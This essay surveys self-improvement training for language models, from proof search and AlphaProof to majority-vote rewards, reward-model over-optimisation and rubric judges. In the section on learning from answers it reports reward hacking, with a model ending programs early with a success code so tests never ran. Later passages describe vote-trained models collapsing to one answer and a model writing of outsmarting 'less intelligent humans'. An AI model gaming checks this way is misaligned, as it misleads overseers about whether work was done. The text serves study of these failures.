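Christiano had argued elsewhere that early technical work would at least reveal whether the world needs a drastic policy response. Dai doubts this because, if work on a safety method makes little progress, the cause could be that competitive safe AI is too hard, that this method is the wrong one, that the researchers aren't good enough, or that they started too early. Optimists could keep choosing among these explanations until it was too late to prepare.

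## Tasks with an automatic checker: mathematics and programming

Among the tasks people want language models to do, formal mathematics and programming are the most similar to Go. A proof assistant verifies every step of a proof, and software tests run a program to check whether it does what it should. Both provide an objective that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Unlike a game of Go, however, a proof has no opponent, and each step can be almost any text.

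### Expert iteration on proofs

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, dealt with both differences. Their prover works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It writes *tactics*, commands that transform whatever remains to be proved. A language model samples the tactics, so nobody has to list the possible moves. As for the opponent, the researchers argued that the key role of self-play is to provide problems of gradually increasing difficulty. They used a large collection of statements instead, some easy and some hard, and the loop needs no proofs for them. Each round has four steps:

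1. The current model searches for a proof of every statement, guided by a value function that favours positions with a short proof ahead.
2. Lean accepts the complete, correct proofs and rejects everything else.
3. The program adds the steps of the accepted proofs to its training data.
4. The original model trains once through all the data and becomes the next prover.

The prover attempted to prove about 25,000 statements from Lean's mathematical library. Between the first iteration and the ninth, the share it could prove rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and its average proof shortened from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. The model had already trained on human proofs of these statements, so the improvement came from proofs it had found itself.

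In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether retraining improves results more than extra search does. They generated 5,600 inequalities, 800 at each of seven difficulty levels, and supplied proofs for only 100 separate easy ones. At the hardest level, a control that kept searching without retraining proved none. Expert iteration proved only six of the 800, but the model had seen no proofs at that level. On competition problems, the prover rarely chained more than two or three non-trivial steps.

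*Prover Agent* (2025) describes two main ways of training later provers, expert iteration and reinforcement learning directly on the proof assistant's verdicts.

### How repeated attempts become training data

A weak model with a checker can produce a surprising amount of good training data. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

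$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. Sampling 16 attempts and checking them therefore yields a correct solution to train on for about four in five such problems. This procedure serves as the expert, and the model making a single attempt is the apprentice.

This calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is still 10%, but with 16 attempts at each problem it now solves only 49% of them, and more attempts cannot raise that above 50%.

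The same limit appears in the ideal version of the training step. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the total probability of the answers that the checker accepts. A network that copied the accepted answers perfectly would follow

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{p(x)} \quad \text{if the checker accepts } y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

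On any problem with $p(x)$ above zero, the new policy always succeeds. This is a very strong policy improvement operator, but it does nothing where $p(x)$ is zero. The network can improve on those problems only by generalising from the ones it has solved.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a loop inspired by expert iteration to reasoning in ordinary English. Their model, GPT-J, wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and the program kept the reasoning if the answer matched the known one. The researchers then trained the original model on the kept reasoning and repeated the cycle. Eventually the loop stopped solving new problems, because the model had nothing to learn from the ones it failed. For those problems, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, as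 if the model had found the answer alone.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model about 30 times larger that had trained on the answers. The original model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right.

Matching a known answer is a much weaker check than Lean's. Each question in CommonsenseQA has five options, so a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time, and the program will keep whatever reasoning came with the guess. With 16 attempts per question, guessing alone would "solve" 97% of the questions. STaR avoids much of this by making one attempt per question in each round, though some bad reasoning must still get through. *EpiCaR* (2026) also associates STaR's focus on accuracy with a loss of calibration, which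 is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, a closer relative of AlphaZero, in July 2024. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the system in *Nature* more than a year later.

In AlphaProof, Lean has the same role as the rules of a board game. A position is the list of goals left to prove, and a move is a tactic. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new list of goals, so it is both a checker and a perfect simulator. A 3-billion-parameter network takes the goals as input, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

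The tree search follows AlphaZero's, with two changes. First, because the possible tactics are unlimited, the program samples some from the network and returns to promising positions to sample more. Second, when a tactic splits a goal into several, the search values the position by the hardest one, since all of them must be proved. In a proof by induction, for example, one tactic creates two goals, the first case and the step from each case to the next. The search scores the position as if an opponent chose which of the two the prover must face.

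The supply of problems was the main obstacle, because people have written far too few formal statements to train on. The researchers used Google's Gemini language model to build a translator, which turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements by producing many versions of each. A wrong translation can still be useful practice, since Lean checks a proof against the translated statement rather than the original problem. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so it can also learn from false ones.

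| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Random weights | A network trained on code, mathematics and human proofs |
| Network's outputs | Move probabilities and expected result | Suggested tactics and expected length of the remaining proof |
| Simulator | The rules of the game | Lean |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search | A similar tree search, with branches that must all succeed |
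| External objective | The result of the game | A proof that Lean accepts, with shorter proofs preferred |
| Policy learns from | The search's visit shares | The tactics in proofs that Lean has accepted |
| Source of problems | Self-play | Translated statements, and variants of a hard problem |

The most original part of AlphaProof deals with problems that the trained system can't solve. In 2022, Polu and colleagues saw no obvious way for a prover to generate easier statements leading up to a hard one. AlphaProof has a language model write a very large number of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, simplifications and generalisations. It then runs the whole training loop on these variants, so the network specialises in that problem and similar ones. Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*. AlphaZero has no equivalent, because its weights stay fixed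 during a match and only the search adapts to the position.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

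AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. These differences matter for a comparison with students, but they don't weaken the evidence that a loop built on search, a learned value function and a checker can work in a domain with an unlimited choice of moves and no opponent.

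### Learning from answers alone

Most language models reason in ordinary prose, where nothing responds to each step as Lean does. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* how far a model could get by learning from final answers alone. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. A simple program rewards those with the right answer, or runs the tests if the task is to write code. Training then compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

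$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions are right and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. Each right solution then has $A_i = 1.73$ and each wrong one has $A_i = -0.58$. Training raises or lowers the probability of each solution in proportion to its $A_i$. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the most useful problems are those it solves some of the time.

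This method is closer to REINFORCE than to AlphaZero. Expert iteration had outperformed REINFORCE in Hex, but here trial and error worked very well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without any worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Trial and error may have worked better here because a pretrained model already solves some hard problems, so it receives useful rewards from the beginning.

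DeepSeek also tried to imitate AlphaGo and AlphaZero directly. The researchers had the model divide its solutions into marked steps, searched over those steps with MCTS, and used the solutions they found to train both the model and a value function. They reported that this failed, partly because text offers exponentially more continuations than a chess position does. They therefore limited how far the search could branch at each point, but this could trap it among mediocre solutions. The search also depends on a value function that can judge unfinished solutions, which they found hard to train. AlphaGo had become stronger by gradually improving its value function, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that. The search did help when the model was in use, if the value function had been trained beforehand.

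AlphaProof's success is consistent with this. Lean immediately rejects an invalid step and lists exactly what remains to be proved, so AlphaProof's value function evaluates a precisely defined position. In a solution written in prose, a mistake can go unnoticed until the end.

Automatic checkers for programs are also easier to fool than Lean. DeepSeek avoided learned judges in this stage of training because a model can learn to exploit them, but tests can have loopholes too, even when they are automatic and exact. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that found a way to end a program early with a code meaning success, so that the tests never ran. This trick became widespread during training.

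### Problems that models set for themselves

Polu and colleagues had to supply their prover with problems, and so did DeepSeek. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a model that invents its own problems and solves them. As proposer, the model writes a short program with an input, and running the program gives the correct output. As solver, it must predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running code shows whether its answer is correct.

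The proposer's reward keeps the problems at a useful difficulty. If the solver's average success on a problem is $s$, the proposer receives $1 - s$, or nothing if the problem is impossible ($s = 0$) or trivial ($s = 1$) for the solver. For example, a problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time gives a reward of 0.75. This provides much of the benefit of self-play in Go, where the opponent was always about as strong as the learner.

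A 7-billion-parameter model already trained for coding improved by about 10 percentage points on average across mathematics and programming tests. The further training used no problems written by people, although the original model had learned from a great deal of human text. The researchers also reported that another model, based on Meta's Llama, wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart other machines and "less intelligent humans". This one strange passage doesn't establish that the model had such an aim, but a checker that runs code would never penalise such a passage.

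*Self-Play SWE-RL*, published by researchers at Meta in December 2025, applies the idea to larger programs. One model inserts bugs into real software projects and then learns to repair them, with tests as the checker. The model gained about 10 points on a standard benchmark of real programming issues, though this training included no such issues. *R-Zero*, also from 2025, replaces the checker with a majority vote among the model's own answers, so the rewards come from the model itself.

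### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether any of this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often at problems it could already solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A model that has only become more reliable gains a lot at $k = 1$ and little or nothing when $k$ is large.

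The trained model can do worse than the base model at large $k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several families of models and training algorithms. Trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but base models overtook them at large $k$. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems of 2024, one base model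 solved four (13.3%) that its trained version missed, and the trained version solved none that the base model missed. The researchers concluded that training had made reasoning already in the base model's distribution more common, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher could add new patterns.

The base models could have solved some AIME problems by luck, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. But the researchers read some of the models' successful solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most of them. Their programming results followed the same pattern, and a correct program is very hard to guess.

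In DeepSeek's experiments, distillation improved a smaller model more than direct reinforcement learning did. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning, while the same base model scored 72.6% after training to imitate solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, which the base models had already practised heavily. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. Its single-attempt success rate rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and about 55 on the puzzles. The trained model also solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Yet on several mathematics benchmarks, the success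 rate when the model was allowed many attempts stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The model improved most on the tasks it had been worst at before training.

The training rule is part of the explanation. He, Fried and Welleck found in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) that, on formal proofs, DeepSeek's algorithm mostly reinforces correct solutions that are already probable and neglects rare ones. Giving extra reward for rare correct proofs improved success over many attempts. The order of the problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

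Both sides have good evidence, and their results are compatible. Training on accepted answers helps with problems the model has never solved only if learning on easier problems generalises to them. Such generalisation occurred with Polu and colleagues' hardest inequalities and NVIDIA's puzzles, but it seems to have occurred less in the mathematics benchmarks that Yue and colleagues tested.

The comparison at large $k$ also has a limit, which Go illustrates. A random Go network gives every legal move some probability, so with enough attempts it would play a superhuman game by accident. With about 250 choices at each of 100 moves, the chance of playing one particular sequence is about 1 in $10^{240}$. Training clearly added ability to AlphaGo Zero, even though its starting network could in principle have produced its best games. The important question is therefore whether the base model could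 find the solution in a practical number of attempts. For the AIME problems, about a thousand were enough.

### Mathematics at the end of 2026

In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. It describes the best systems as superhuman at finding such solutions. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

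| Date of result | Result | What is public about how the system ran |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether smooth fluid motion can break down | Many agents, working for about 88 hours |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation for an average result; about 4,000 problems attempted |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | An Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, worked with internal Claude models |
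| 24 November | Disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming | An internal OpenAI model |

Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the November pair the two big open problems in optimization.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the October results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the system was doing much more than searching for a single object that breaks a rule. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have issues (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), and within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

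The published accounts don't establish that an AlphaZero-style loop produced these results, although mathematics has the checker that such a loop needs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October announcement, covers the computation used, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not how the company trained the model. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dates the start of training to 28 August. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human guidance for the Hirsch result.

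The training data is uncertain as well. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related problems with Alpöge, had put unpublished drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which he says he asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had looked at the drafts. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026).

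In the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI's agents first reached their solution, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. AlphaProof, by contrast, worked in Lean throughout. The 88-hour run was amplification because many calls to a model achieved more than one call could. It would also be expert iteration if OpenAI had trained a later model on what the agents found, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

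## Tasks without a win condition

Lean can reject a faulty proof, but no program can tell whether an essay, a policy recommendation or a research plan is good. People can often say which of two essays they prefer, but their judgments are slow, expensive and sometimes contradictory, and a training loop needs a great many of them. Developers have therefore tried cheaper substitutes for the win or loss that a game provides.

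Suppose a model writes twenty proposals for easing a city's traffic, and the training program must select which to reinforce. It can score them with a *reward model*, a network trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. It can have the model grade its own proposals. Or it can reinforce whichever recommendation appears most often. Only the reward model adds some information from outside the model being trained, because people supplied its training data. The other two methods can at best bring out information the model already has.

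### Learned ratings

A program that searches for answers with high predicted ratings also tends to find answers that the predictor overrates. This is *over-optimisation*, a case of Goodhart's law. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops. Human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then either selected a language model's answers for high scores from a small reward model or trained the language model to produce such answers, and recorded how the gold score changed.

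The simplest method of selection is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program returns the one with the highest predicted rating. If an answer ranks above a fraction $u$ of all the answers the model might give, this makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. With $n = 4$, the very best answer becomes four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers returned gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy:

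$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula measures how hard the program selects, whatever the scores mean. Writing $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and 0 is the average score without selection. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and then falls. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it would change like this:

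| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

In this example, the last 59,000 answers make the result worse. The researchers chose the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment at $n = 60{,}000$ and found that the formula still held. Reinforcement learning against the reward model produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ replacing the second $d$ in the formula.

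Random error explains part of the shortfall. If the predicted rating is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, an answer that looks two points better than average is really one point better. Selection then gives half the predicted gain, but it never does harm. Since the gold score did fall, the reward models must have made another kind of error too, perhaps giving high scores to answers unlike any in their training data.

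Bigger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The peak came at about the same point with a larger language model. The common precaution of penalizing movement away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

All of these results measure one network's disagreement with another. Human raters are less consistent than a gold model, and their curve could have a different shape. Later work still supports the basic effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. *Reward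 Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using several reward models at once reduces it somewhat. This should help when one model overrates an answer, but not when they all make the same mistake.

When AlphaZero's network overrates a position, the results of later games correct the error. Correcting a reward model's errors requires people to rate the new answers too, which is the work the reward model was meant to save.

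### Agreement among samples

Voting takes much less work, but it needs answers that a program can compare for a match. Two good essays are never the same, so most tests of voting use mathematics, where researchers can also look up the correct answers afterwards.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions, the program took the most common answer as correct, and solutions that matched it earned a reward of 1. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, it did almost as well as when it trained on the real answers. After training, a smaller model scored more than 20 points higher with a single attempt than it had originally scored with a majority vote over 16 attempts. It had therefore surpassed its first teacher, the majority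 vote, as the later apprentices surpassed theirs in Hex.

This is surprising because the votes were often wrong. At the start of the AIME run, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose that out of 100 solutions, 13 are right, 17 share one wrong answer and 70 are scattered among other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 17 and wrongly gives the 13 nothing, but it correctly gives the 70 nothing, so 70 of the 100 rewards are correct.

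A high share of correct rewards is less reassuring than it sounds, because the only answers reinforced in this example are wrong. The gains depend on the questions where the vote is right, and on the errors from other questions not adding up. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the explanation in whether the errors across a batch of questions share a component. If they push the network in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel.

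On a single question, a popular error has nothing to cancel it. Suppose that 60% of samples give the same wrong answer, 30% give the right one and 10% are scattered. The program rewards the 60%. Under DeepSeek's group comparison, each of them gets an advantage of +0.82, and each right answer gets −1.22. To follow this over several rounds, let each round double the weight of the rewarded answer relative to the others:

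| Round | Popular error, with voting | Right answer, with voting | Right answer, with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 19% | 46% |
| 2 | 86% | 11% | 63% |
| 3 | 92% | 6% | 77% |
| 4 | 96% | 3% | 87% |

With voting, the average reward is the share of samples that give the most popular answer. It rises from 0.60 to 0.96 while accuracy falls from 30% to 3%. A larger vote makes the popular wrong answer more likely to win. Even if the other 40% of samples all gave the right answer, a vote among 15 samples would still choose the wrong one 79% of the time, and a vote among 101 would do so about 98% of the time.

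*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version, in which training on votes drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1 whether or not that answer is true. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and restores a checker by using an outside tool to overturn popular errors.

Longer training can make a model's performance collapse, which is much worse than settling some questions wrongly. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same reward as Zuo and colleagues, with 32 solutions per question, but trained the model on thousands of problems and tested it on different ones. At its best, the model scored about twice as well as before training. On two of three training sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers. On the third and hardest, a collection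 of 17,398 competition problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving slowly.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximized the reward because it measured only agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of wrong answers that earned full reward, both from a model trained on science questions. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then answered 0. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Errors like these have something in common, so a larger batch would not cancel them.

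The two 2025 studies conflict less than they seem to. Zuo and colleagues wrote that rewards based on votes mitigate reward hacking, but the 2024 AIME, on which they trained, has only 30 questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the same 30, their model didn't collapse either. They suspect that it soon settled on one answer to each question, so every sample agreed and there was nothing left to learn. With a steady supply of new questions, training keeps rewarding agreement, and the easiest way to earn that reward is to give every question the same answer.

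TTRL also helped less where the model had less relevant knowledge. Its gain on MATH-500 shrank from 45 points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. With true answers to only 1% of the problems, they could tell when to stop training. Taking votes from the original model instead of the model in training kept training stable and gave comparable results. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they judged how easy a problem was by the size of its majority. *Co-rewarding* (2025), which compares a model's answers with its answers to rephrased questions, stayed stable on three models where plain voting declined sharply. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers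 many more such safeguards and concludes that they reduce the bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still listed as an obstacle the lack of a formal account of when such labels can be trusted.

### When a model can judge its own answers

A minority answer can win if the model recognises it as better. Many people find it easier to spot a hole in an argument than to write an argument without one, and the same might be true of a language model. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity they could measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of the answers from model $f$, and let $f[w]$ be the same model after a judge has filtered or reweighted its answers. The *generation–verification gap* is

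$$\mathrm{gap} = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them right, and then judges them itself, approving 32 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 approved answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If the model had approved 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, only 40% of the approved answers would be right and the gap would be zero, however confident the model was in its judgments.

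One round of training on the approved answers improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever is lost in copying, so improvement is guaranteed only if the gap exceeds that loss. Expert iteration had to meet the same condition in Hex, with search in the role that the judge's filter plays here.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models. On school mathematics, it was zero or negative for most of the smallest models. With suitable methods of judging, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining. On two other tasks, it mostly vanished:

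| Model (Qwen-2) | Factual questions: accuracy | Factual questions: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | below 0.1 points | 0.6% | below 0.1 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | below 1 point | 2.1% | slightly negative |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | below 1 point | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either, so having models judge their own answers doesn't improve trivia accuracy at any model size. A finished Sudoku grid, by contrast, is easy to check in principle, but only the largest model could do this reliably. Filtering its answers roughly tripled its accuracy.

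When the process was repeated on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to find at least one right answer in many attempts, which suggests that they had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term *sharpening* for what such a loop does while it still works. The loop shifts a model towards the answers it already rates most highly, such as those it gives the highest probability. This can help because a model doesn't always produce its highest-rated answer. Suppose it begins an answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.30. After B, one ending has a probability of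 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36 and is the most likely of all. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to A and misses that answer.

A long answer can continue in far too many ways to compare them all, so finding the answer a model rates highest takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues speak of "hidden knowledge", which self-training can make available with little computation. This is a very pure form of amplification and distillation. It has the same limit as Yudkowsky's recurrent network, because once the model always gives the answer it rates highest, repeating the loop brings no further improvement, and if that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the error permanent.

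A further difficulty with essays is that they have no known answers, which Song and colleagues needed to compute the gap. Without a measure of true quality, nobody can tell whether the gap is positive or negative. The model's own marks are a poor guide, since every model gave ten most often when asked for marks out of ten.

The gap probably varies within a single piece of open-ended work. A model may well detect that the third page of its essay contradicts the first. But judging a research plan requires predicting what the experiments will find, which is more like answering a trivia question, because the judge either has or lacks the relevant knowledge.

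Song and colleagues also paired different models as writer and judge. With the judge fixed, the gap shrank as the writer became more capable, because its remaining mistakes were harder to see. That is a bad sign for human oversight, since people don't improve with each training run. Christiano's proposal is meant to address this by giving the human judge better help with each run.

### Written criteria and model judges

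A judge who gives one overall mark has plenty of room to reward length or polish. Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce that room with a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, train models on rubrics written for each prompt. With explicit weights, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

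where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known one, this becomes ordinary training on checkable answers.

A rubric for the traffic proposals might ask whether each one estimates its cost (weight 3), gives evidence for its forecast (3), compares the plan with an alternative (2) and names who would lose out (2). A proposal that meets every criterion except evidence for its forecast scores 0.7. A model can answer any of these questions more reliably than it can judge whether a policy is good, and a person can read the rubric and object to it.

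The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes gains from using rubrics as rewards. In one study, combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics have also helped in mathematics, where they can penalise a spurious step that a check of the final answer would miss. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) aims to exploit the generation–verification gap in tasks without a checker. It also assumes that a model can apply criteria it can't yet satisfy.

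But a proposal with an invented cost estimate meets the first criterion unless the judge looks the figure up. A rubric also can't reward a consideration that its author forgot. The formula is still a learned or model-made score, so optimizing for it could still produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Better criteria should delay the peak, but measuring by how much requires a judge that was not used in training.

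### What independent human judges find

Many studies of over-optimisation used another model as that final judge, including the gold model of 2022 and GPT-4 in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides more direct evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

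In one task that called for judgment, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers graded them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than real usefulness, but human experts still saw clear progress within a year on work that no program can score.

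In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A model judge has to score arguments during training, so a writer trained against such a judge would inherit its weaknesses.

It is unclear from these results how much of the progress came from rubrics or model judges. Larger models and training on mathematics and code could have produced some of it, if skills learned there carry over. Work inside AI companies suggests they carry over only partly. OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks its employees had set them than on METR's original, easily checked tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as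 Google's. Real work differs from benchmarks in many ways, so the lack of a checker can't account for all of that difference.

### People who divide the question

Iterated amplification would replace the missing result differently, by having a person split the question and combine the answers. A rubric does a little of this by dividing one hard judgment into several easier ones, but it is fixed before the model answers. Christiano's overseer could follow up on the answer. If a cost estimate looked suspicious, the overseer could ask a copy of the model where the figure came from, then ask another copy to check the source.

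His proposal has been tested much less than reward models or votes. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm replaced the person, and every task had a known answer. In the closest large-scale test, a 2021 OpenAI project that Christiano worked on, a model summarised whole books. It summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. This showed that dividing a task can enable people to judge it. However, a fixed procedure divided the text, and the training signal still came from a reward model that had learned from human ratings.

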